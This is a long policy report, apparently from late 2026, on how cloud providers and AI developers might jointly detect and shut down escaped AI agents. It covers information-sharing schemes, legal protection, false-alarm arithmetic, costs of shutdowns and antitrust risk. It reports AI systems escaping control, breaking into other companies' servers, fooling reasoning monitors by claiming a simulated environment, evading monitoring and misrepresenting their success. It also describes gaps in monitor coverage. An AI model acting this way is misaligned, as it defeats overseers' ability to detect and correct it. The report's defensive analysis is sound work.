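#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers its six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about weaknesses in AI models, such as ways to get around safeguards, and about threats, which are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. They may also share information about "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or act autonomously.

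Stolen weights would fit the agreement well, since theft is a threat to a model. An agent that had escaped its operator's control would fit less well. Members could share the finding that a model is capable of escaping, but the category for such findings mainly covers what models can do, not where one is currently running.

The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, all for safety or security, including improving detection systems, testing models and strengthening incident response plans. None expressly covers suspending a customer's account. If OpenAI told Amazon that an address belonged to a suspect AI, Amazon's lawyers could probably justify searching for the address as threat detection. They might want a clearer basis for closing the account, which a short amendment could provide.

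The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of known tricks for bypassing safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The report gives no figures for how much members shared or how quickly, and nobody outside the group seems to have checked the results. The Forum's next step is a trial with other leading AI developers, which would not include the carriers and utilities that a joint protocol needs.

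#### The planned AI-ISAC

The White House announced an ISAC for AI in its July 2025 AI strategy, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still considering how to divide leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had.

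CISA's position has since become less certain. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommended designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that by November the White House had set up its own AI task force, and CISA was absent from public discussion of it. Companies that want an ISAC for AI soon may have to build it themselves, as the banks did in 1999.

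#### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services coordinate their work on software flaws that AI models discover. It is meant to stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws and to speed up repairs. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that utilities and banks are among the expected users, but the White House would not name any participants. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though the project might help organisations decide what to repair first.

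Gold Eagle is the only one of the four that is both running and intended for power companies, but it deals with flaws, not attacks in progress. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels. Gold Eagle could tell a cloud company that its login software had a flaw, but a warning that an agent was exploiting the flaw would have to go through another channel.

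#### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the most relevant of these to a joint protocol. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed it three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invites cloud providers and infrastructure operators to help shape SAFE, and describes SAFE's aim as shared learning, not blame or enforcement.

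Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what members would have to report, including an AI system that gets into another company's systems without permission, one that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised, and some near misses. The draft specifies that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Under that rule, it would not have mattered whether OpenAI's agents had only been trying to pass a test. The rule also makes the definition much easier to apply than California's, which depends on whether a model deceived its developer.

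The deadlines are better suited to learning from incidents than to responding to them. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. If Hugging Face's reporting period had started on Monday 13 July, its report would have been due on Friday 17 July, four days after the attack on its servers ended. That report could still have helped OpenAI, whose own cluster the agents compromised on 19 July, but only if SAFE had passed on the addresses the same day.

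Members would also have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, credentials and permissions. Cloud companies that adopted the draft would already have the log-preservation step of a joint protocol and would need to add only a faster channel and a duty to search.

#### A possible home outside AI

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which launched in May 2026, isn't an AI body, but its membership is closer to what a joint protocol requires. *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* (Business News This Week) reports that the alliance had nearly 50 leading companies in communications, energy, finance, information technology, transport and water before it expanded in November. The alliance also exchanges information with the ISACs. At its launch, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reported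 that its biggest goal was to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis. AI developers and cloud companies could ask the alliance to host an exercise with carriers and utilities, which would be quicker than recruiting them one at a time.

### Legal protection

A company that warns its competitors takes a legal risk. If Northcloud sends a customer's records to Southcloud, the customer may sue for breach of confidence. A regulator may treat the warning as an admission of poor security, and a journalist may obtain it from a government agency through a freedom-of-information request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report.

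In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring their networks and sharing information about cyber threats, provided they follow its rules, such as removing personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. The Act also gives some protection under antitrust law, keeps shared information confidential, and limits how regulators can use it in enforcement.

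An internet address or stolen password that an agent used in an attack would very probably qualify as a cyber threat indicator, the law's term for protected information. A developer's suspicion that its model is hiding something might not, unless it pointed to an attack or a security flaw. The protection for sending a warning also doesn't cover acting on it. The law lets companies defend their own systems, but it excludes measures that substantially harm another party's information without that party's consent. A cloud company that suspended an innocent customer because of a competitor's warning would therefore probably have to rely on its contract with that customer. The exemption for sharing evidence also does not settle whether competitors may agree to refuse service.

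Even this limited protection is temporary. The law was due to expire in September 2025 and has lapsed twice since, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension, part of a short-term funding bill in September 2026, lasts until 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a provision in the House's defence bill that would renew the law until 2035 and add definitions for AI. Thirty-five business associations have asked Congress to keep the provision. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

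A joint protocol should not depend on a law that is due to expire in a few days. The parties could write confidentiality terms and promises not to sue each other into their own agreement. These terms would bind the parties even if the law lapsed, but they would not stop a customer or a regulator from taking action.

CISA's new council, ANCHOR-CI, also doesn't protect companies from lawsuits over what they share. It succeeds a council where government and infrastructure companies met from 2006 until the Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. The department can exempt such a council from the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees so that companies can speak frankly, but only Congress can protect them from lawsuits. ANCHOR-CI may therefore be a reasonable place to negotiate a joint protocol with officials, but it can't replace the 2015 law.

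On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed how infrastructure companies might report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Aviation has a system that works, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others confidentially report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names before it analyses the reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE is modelled on this system. SAFE copies the confidential reports but cannot offer such a waiver. Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but they have so far only had to comment on a draft, so their willingness to report embarrassing incidents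 is untested.

### From sharing to joint action

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shows how competitors can move from exchanging information to responding together. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. Their main tool was a shared database of hashes, short digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a video or image without receiving a copy of it.

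On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. The first user report reached Facebook 29 minutes after the stream began. In the next 24 hours the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. People kept editing the video to get past the filters, and Facebook added fingerprints of more than 800 versions to a database it shared with other companies. The database worked as designed, but the companies had no agreed way to declare an emergency or coordinate during one.

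GIFCT therefore created the Content Incident Protocol. It applies when an attacker or accomplice has filmed or streamed a murder or attempted murder during a terrorist or mass-violence attack, and the footage is spreading on members' services or seems likely to. GIFCT's staff decide whether a case qualifies. Once they declare an incident, they alert every member, and members add fingerprints of the footage to the database under a special label. GIFCT keeps companies and governments informed until the spread slows, then reviews the response with governments and outside groups.

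GIFCT first activated the protocol in October 2019, after a man used Twitch to stream his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. It did so again after shootings in Glendale, Arizona, in 2020 and in Buffalo and Memphis in 2022. It has since added lower levels for less severe cases. These levels resemble an escalation ladder and let companies practise working together more often than the full protocol alone would.

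Members receive the declaration and the fingerprints at about the same time, but each company still decides under its own rules whether to remove a video. Most will remove footage of a massacre because their rules already forbid it, so the protocol gets nearly simultaneous action without any company having promised to act. A joint protocol could use the same method for stolen weights, since every large cloud company already bans customers from running stolen property and would need only the evidence and a time to act. The method would work less well where providers' terms differ, as they might for an agent that had rented a server with its owner's card.

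The Buffalo attack shows that a fast response by one company may achieve little. Twitch ended the stream less than two minutes after the shooting started, but someone had already saved a copy. A version on Streamable, a video site outside GIFCT, received more than three million views before the site removed it. Links to that version spread on Facebook, although Facebook was a member. For AI providers, the equivalent would be a cloud company that stops one copy of an agent while another starts at a small host outside the protocol. The coordinator should at least be able to warn non-members.

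It is hard to tell how much the protocol has reduced the spread of such videos. Far fewer copies of the Halle footage circulated than of the Christchurch footage, but the Halle footage also started with a much smaller audience, since only about five people had watched it live. GIFCT declared the Halle and Buffalo incidents on the day of each attack. A delay of some hours may be acceptable for a video that people will keep posting for weeks, but not for agents that spread as fast as those in July.

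Critics have focused on accountability. In 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek called arrangements like this "content cartels", because a few large companies set rules for everyone and outsiders can't easily see or challenge the results. That same year, human rights groups objected that no independent body could inspect the database, that governments might use it to get lawful speech removed, and that companies were deleting footage that could serve as evidence of war crimes. GIFCT has since published more about its work and commissioned a human rights assessment, but outsiders still can't examine the database freely.

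A joint protocol can most easily address the complaint about evidence, because its first step is to preserve records. The complaint about secrecy is harder to address, since providers have a good reason to hide from a suspect AI how they detect it. They could let an independent auditor see every entry and publish how many accounts each company suspended and how many it restored. Errors in a shared list also spread further than one company's errors. A wrong fingerprint might remove a news report from several sites, whereas a wrong credential could take a hospital's booking system offline at three clouds. Each entry should therefore record who submitted it and expire after a few days unless someone confirms it, and a customer who gets an entry corrected should not have to ask each provider separately.

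## False alarms and missed alarms

A joint protocol can cut off a customer whose software is behaving properly (a false alarm) or do nothing during a real incident (a missed alarm). Better detectors reduce both errors, but if real incidents are rare, most alarms will be false even with a very accurate detector.

### Why most alarms would be false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 AI system in 10,000 has an incident in a given month. A detector catches 95% of incidents, and each month it also fires for 0.1% of the systems that are behaving normally.

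Among 10,000 systems, one has an incident, and the detector will probably catch it. But the detector also fires for about ten of the other 9,999. Of roughly 11 alarms, only one is real. More exactly, the chance p that an alarm is real is

p = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of systems with an incident (the base rate), d is the share of incidents the detector catches, and f is the share of normal systems for which it fires. With these numbers, p is about 9%.

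A protocol covering 200 such systems would have about 2.4 false alarms a year (200 × 12 × 0.001). A real incident would occur about once every four years, so the parties would deal with about ten false alarms for every real incident they caught.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of incidents, which nobody has measured. About half of the alarms would be real if 1 system in 1,000 had an incident each month, but only about 1% would be if the rate were 1 in 100,000.

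The base rate also depends on what counts as an incident. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In some sessions, agents added code to a project's main version without permission. A detector for such behaviour would often be right, but nearly all of its alarms would be false alarms for a joint protocol, because the operator could deal with the agent without involving other providers.

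### Two detectors are better only if they differ

An obvious remedy is to require a second detector to agree. The table uses the same invented numbers and gives both detectors the same accuracy.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms that are real | False alarms a year, 200 systems | Incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector fires | 9% | 2.4 | 5% |
| Either of two independent detectors fires | 5% | 4.8 | 0.25% |
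| Two independent detectors both fire | 99% | 0.0024 | 9.75% |
| Both fire, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 15% | 1.2 | 9.75% |

If the two detectors are independent, requiring both to fire removes almost all of the false alarms. It also nearly doubles the misses, because the rule misses any incident that either detector misses. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the extra misses remain, but the rule removes far fewer false alarms, and 85% of its alarms are still false.

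Detectors that monitor the same signal can produce the same false alarms. If two cloud companies both flag unusually large transfers, a customer moving a backup between them will set off both detectors. A quorum rule should therefore require different kinds of evidence, such as a victim's complaint and a matching credential.

Repeated checks by the same monitor add even less. Anthropic tested monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Twenty escaped detection in all ten trials, and eight were caught every time. The monitoring caught between 23% and 47% of all attempts, depending on how it did on the other 12 attacks. If each trial had given it an independent chance of about 35% of catching the attack, only about 1% of attacks would have escaped all ten. Half of the attacks did, so there were some that the monitoring could not detect.

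A suspect AI may also mislead several monitors in the same way. For an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic ran newer monitors on the records of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Another monitor reading the same reasoning might well have accepted it too, whereas a record of the upload would not have depended on what the model wrote.

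Experience alone can't establish that two detectors are independent. To be 95% confident that one detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% a month, the parties would need about 3,000 system-months without a false alarm, or 15 months with 200 systems. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate that two independent detectors should achieve together would take about 1,250 years with the same 200 systems. The 99% in the table is therefore only as reliable as the argument that the two kinds of evidence have different causes. A company that quotes a figure like this should have to make that argument.

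### How accurate monitors are now

The invented detector, with its 0.1% false-alarm rate, is much more accurate than the ones researchers have tested on AI agents. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used the OpenAgentSafety safety tests to measure how well an AI auditor recognised harmful behaviour in records of agents' actions. The auditor caught 81.5% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A cheaper version, which used tuned rules to decide when to call the auditor, caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%.

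If the cheaper version checked one record a month for each of 200 systems, it would raise about 12 false alarms a month. At the hypothetical base rate, about 1 alarm in 800 would be real. This comparison probably overstates false alarms, because the safe records in a safety test may look more suspicious than a cloud's ordinary traffic. Even so, the false-alarm rate would have to be almost 60 times lower to match the hypothetical detector's.

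Researchers often accept error rates that would be unworkable for a shutdown. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell an agent that cheats from one that honestly fails. Its main pass mark allows false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, which may be reasonable when a false alarm only means that someone reads a transcript. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) concludes that its AI auditors weren't accurate enough for settings where sabotage is rarer than in the study.

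Companies also miss incidents because their monitors don't cover the right activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, says that one monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic checked 25% of the potentially impactful actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models used tools. All the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Even if an agent took 500 harmful actions there, random sampling at that rate would have only about a 63% chance of picking up at least one, and the monitor would then have to recognise the harm from that one action.

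The same post describes agents that no monitor covered. One deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has since improved its monitoring and containment, so these sampling rates may already be out of date.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for about 11 months, a setting meant for internal use disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. After excluding deliberate safety testing, the company found no concerning misuse in the remaining 62. A joint protocol should therefore treat a detector that has stopped reporting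 as a fault to investigate, because a disabled detector and a month without incidents both produce no alerts.

Anthropic's September assessment also suggests how rare serious cases can be. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which narrowed them to 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. If Claude's review had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check for four real incidents. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out the set containing that incident.

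OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) gives more encouraging results on speed. In a replay of the July break-in, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A live case in September is better evidence, because OpenAI couldn't have tuned the system to it beforehand. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

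A replay shows what a monitor can catch, but not how often it would interrupt normal work. OpenAI's layered design limits such interruptions by allowing false alarms in the first layer and checking them in later ones. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI also sends the later layers a random 5% of the activity that the first layer classified as harmless. Cloud companies should copy this check because otherwise they would learn about missed alarms only from victims.

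### When a shutdown is worth its cost

An alarm that is only 9% likely to be real may still justify action, depending on what is at stake. A simple rule is to act when

p × e × L > C.

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss the incident would cause, e is the share of that loss the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure. The left side is the average loss the measure would prevent. The parties pay C whether or not the alarm is real.

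Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an incident would cause $500 billion in losses and that acting would avert half of them. A measure that costs $5 billion is worthwhile if p is above 2%, and one that costs $100 billion is worthwhile if p is above 40%. An alarm from a single detector, which puts p at 9%, would justify only the cheaper measure. Alarms from two detectors would justify the $100 billion measure if the detectors were independent, but not if they shared half of their false alarms.

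But p has to be the probability of an incident of the size in question. The 9% covers real incidents of every size, and most would probably be closer to the July break-in than to a $500 billion disaster. If 1 real incident in 100 were that large, p would fall to about 0.09%, and even the $5 billion measure would fail the test. In an emergency, people could easily make the mistake of combining the probability of ordinary incidents with the loss from the worst one imaginable.

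### What large outages have cost

Past outages give a rough idea of C. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million.

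On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon Web Services' northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of organisations for up to 15 hours. Estimates of the losses were uncertain even after the event. Parametrix put the cost to American companies at $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, put the insured losses at $38 million to $581 million.

An emergency shutdown of one large cloud region might therefore cost between several hundred million and a few billion dollars. A planned shutdown could cost less than these accidents if the operator had time to save customers' work. It could also cost more, because Amazon's engineers tried to restore service as fast as they could, whereas responders to a suspect AI would keep the region closed until they had searched it.

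The CrowdStrike case also shows why providers need to define "reversible" carefully. The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired by hand, which took days. Before calling a measure reversible, providers should test both how long they take to undo it and how long customers take to recover.

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns policymakers that harm rises quickly with the breadth of a measure. Cutting power to an entire data centre, for example, may cause more collateral damage than cutting power to one chip. CSET advises responders to look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. It thinks the extent of an incident may justify broad measures, such as when an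 agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

This advice fits the decision rule. If suspending one account would avert nearly as much of the loss as closing a region, closing the region would cause more disruption but prevent little additional loss. Responders should therefore compare each measure with the next narrower one, as well as with doing nothing.

Customers could lower C by preparing for shutdowns. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model and so would suffer more from losing access to it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards". Customers briefly experienced this kind of disruption during the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models.

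### Where the rule breaks down

The rule is least reliable when nobody can estimate L, which is likely in the cases people worry about most. Someone who thinks a suspect AI could cause $500 trillion in losses would approve the $100 billion measure at a probability of 0.04%, and so would shut down half the country's computing on almost any alarm. Someone who expects $50 million in losses would never close a cloud region. The formula doesn't settle their disagreement, and in an emergency people may act on the most frightening guess.

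The parties can make some decisions without agreeing on L. Suppose that suspending a single account costs its owner $10,000 and would avert half of the loss. At a 9% chance of a real incident, this is worthwhile for any loss above about $230,000, so both people in the example would approve it. The parties could check each measure across a wide range of losses and put in the contract only those that are worthwhile on nearly everyone's estimate. For the rest, they could set a minimum standard of evidence in advance, when nobody is under pressure to pick a number.

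The share averted, e, is nearly as hard to estimate. If a suspect AI already has copies outside the protocol, shutting down the participating clouds may achieve very little, so a larger danger doesn't by itself justify a larger shutdown. With e at one tenth instead of one half, the $5 billion measure is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real, and the $100 billion measure isn't worthwhile even if the alarm is certain to be real.

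The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more information. Suppose that 30 minutes of checking would settle whether the alarm was real, but the delay would reduce the share of harm averted from 50% to 45%. In the $500 billion example, acting immediately on a 9% alarm with the $5 billion measure has an expected net benefit of about $17 billion. Checking first raises this to about $19 billion, because the parties don't pay for the measure when the alarm is false. For an agent that spreads within minutes, the delay could reduce the share averted much more, and acting first would be better.

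The people who bear the losses from a false alarm are often not the people who would be harmed by a missed one. A cloud company that must compensate suspended customers may wait too long to act, while one whose contracts exclude all liability may suspend customers too readily, even a hospital whose patients could die as a result. The parties could share the cost of false alarms by compensating wrongly suspended customers from a common fund, so that no single company has a strong reason to delay a suspension.

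### What repeated false alarms do to people

False alarms also make the next alarm less effective. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound so often that staff become slower to respond, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents over three and a half years. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that 87% of alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours, though this may be partly because nurses with many alarms were also busier.

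The evidence from tornado warnings is more mixed. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people said they took shelter. Self-reports may be inaccurate, so the casualty figures deserve somewhat more weight. Sheltering disrupts a household very little, which might help people tolerate false alarms.

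On-call engineers, like nurses and unlike residents of a tornado zone, deal with many alerts from many systems, and each response takes time away from other work. Even after filtering, Anthropic's monitoring sent about 50 cases a week to its researchers for manual review, according to the August blog post. A joint protocol with 2.4 false alarms a year would cause little fatigue. The risk is that staff may handle ten false alarms before the first real incident and learn from them that the right response is to cancel.

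This habit would be especially harmful with a presumptive trigger, which relies on people to cancel only when they have a good reason. If experienced staff wrongly cancelled 30% of real alarms (another invented figure), a detector that caught 95% of incidents would lead to action in only about 67% of them. The protocol should require whoever cancels to record the innocent explanation, so others can check it.

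People can miss things because they are rare, even when no false alarm has misled them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports reduce this problem by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens, which keeps staff alert and shows managers how many of the fakes staff miss. Cloud companies could similarly use harmless test agents, but their staff mustn't come to assume that every convincing alarm is a test.

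Customers may also lose patience with false alarms. ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports the security company Check Point's warning that users may find ways around controls that interrupt their work too readily. Check Point has an interest in saying this because it sells an alternative approach, but the warning is plausible. A firm that had lost service twice to false alarms might hide its agents' traffic or move to a cloud outside the protocol, and the remaining parties would then see less of what its agents were doing.

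### Cheap first steps

The usual reply is that a protocol can tolerate many false alarms if its first steps cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. The escalation ladder is based on the same reasoning. If an alarm from either of two detectors were enough to start preserving logs, 200 systems would produce about five false alarms a year, and the detectors would miss only 1 incident in 400.

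This is mostly right, but preserving logs doesn't stop anything. It helps only if someone reads them soon enough to find stronger evidence, so the parties need to staff the investigation as well as automate the first step. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga made a related point when CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for AI agents. He told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time" (*CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*).

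Check Point's alternative is another step that causes little disruption. It checks each action an agent plans against the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions, and offers the agent a safe way to continue. In the company's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no controls. An operator could use this for an agent that is merely overzealous. A cloud company usually couldn't, because it doesn't know what task the customer gave the agent.

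False alarms may also fall repeatedly on the same customers. The calculation of 2.4 a year assumes that every normal system has the same small chance of triggering one, but some businesses' normal work regularly looks suspicious. A firm that uses AI agents to test other companies' security might account for most of a protocol's false alarms, and a one-hour suspension that does little harm once could ruin the firm if it happened every month. The parties should keep a record of explanations they have already checked and consult it before acting again. Each entry should cover a specific activity and expire after a while, because otherwise a suspect AI could avoid detection by operating from the security firm's account.

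Some simple measures work even if every detector misses the incident. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends short-lived credentials for agents, as the NCSC does. If the accounting firm's agent had needed a person to renew its access each evening, both copies would have lost access to the model by the next day, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. A forgotten renewal would interrupt legitimate overnight work, but the firm could set the time limit itself, without an agreement with any other company.

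## Abuse by competitors, governments and attackers

A joint protocol could cut off the wrong customer through honest error or through abuse, which means deliberately using the protocol for another purpose, such as hurting a competitor, silencing a critic or causing an outage. More accurate detectors reduce honest errors but do less to prevent abuse, because an abuser can choose which evidence to report or make it up.

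### Competitors

Several of the cloud companies that would run a joint protocol also make models that compete with the AI systems they would judge. Google makes the Gemini models and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon makes the Nova models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Microsoft has its own models and held about 27% of OpenAI after that company reorganised in October 2025. All three also resell Anthropic's models, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions.

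Suppose Northcloud owns a stake in one developer, and a competing developer runs its service at Southcloud. Northcloud could report a suspicious match between accounts and get the competitor suspended in the week of a product launch. Agents' traffic often looks odd, so Northcloud could do this without forging anything, by reporting every doubtful case involving a competitor and overlooking similar cases among its own partners. It could also be slow to approve a restart, or use the shared records to learn who the competitor's customers are.

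Copyright law suggests how often this might happen. Since 1998, American copyright owners have been able to get material removed from websites by sending a notice, without going to court. The legal scholars Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found in 2006 that 57% of the notices asking Google to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Many of these complaints may have been justified, since competitors are the most likely to copy. But if reports are easy to send and take effect immediately, competitors will send many.

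### When refusing service together is illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company can generally choose its customers, but if several companies agree not to serve someone, the agreement may be an illegal group boycott.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so the parties can't defend the agreement by explaining why they made it. Which rule applies could decide a case about a joint shutdown protocol, because the parties' main defence would be their reason for acting.

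The Supreme Court used to condemn boycotts almost automatically. In 1941 it ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The guild argued that the copying was unlawful, but the Court held that even unlawful copying would not justify a private boycott. Cloud companies that jointly cut off a suspected lawbreaker would be relying on a similar argument.

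*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) is an even closer case. The exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private wires to a securities dealer in Dallas, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court accepted that the exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members, but held that this duty did not excuse a joint disconnection without notice or a hearing.

Since 1985 the Court has mostly reserved per se treatment for boycotts by companies that have market power or exclusive access to something the target needs to compete. A protocol among a few small hosts would probably fall outside this category. One that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google might not, since together they received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's estimates. The target would also matter, because suspending a rival developer might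 improve a cloud company's market position, while suspending an accounting firm's runaway agent would not.

### How the risk varies with a scheme's design

No court seems to have ruled on a joint AI shutdown. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare about Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing, is the most useful analysis. The article covers developers that agree to limit their own output, not cloud companies that refuse to serve others, but much of its reasoning applies to both. The last column of the table below extends that reasoning to a joint shutdown protocol.

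| Design | Felstead's view of a pause | Likely position of a joint protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Little concern, because there is no agreement | Similar, if each company relies on its own evidence and contract terms |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | More defensible than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still limits another's output | Safer if each provider can refuse to act on the coordinator's message |
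| The companies sign a binding agreement | Much higher risk, and possibly illegal per se | The highest risk, especially if the customer competes with one of the parties |
| A law requires the companies to act | The problem largely disappears | Similar, within the limits of the law |

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also help to prove an illegal agreement. They include firm commitments, duties to notify the others, verification and penalties for companies that break the pause. A joint protocol needs most of these features. Letting each company decide for itself carries the least legal risk, but would do little to stop two copies of an agent from restarting each other.

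Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Providers in a joint protocol would have a somewhat better argument, because they would still compete for every customer on price and quality, and would refuse service only to particular accounts for a limited time. But they can't be sure a court would accept the distinction.

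Legal uncertainty alone may keep companies out of the scheme. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of it. According to an article in Just Security, in-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. That would seriously hinder a joint response in the first half-hour of an incident.

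### Parler's suit against Amazon

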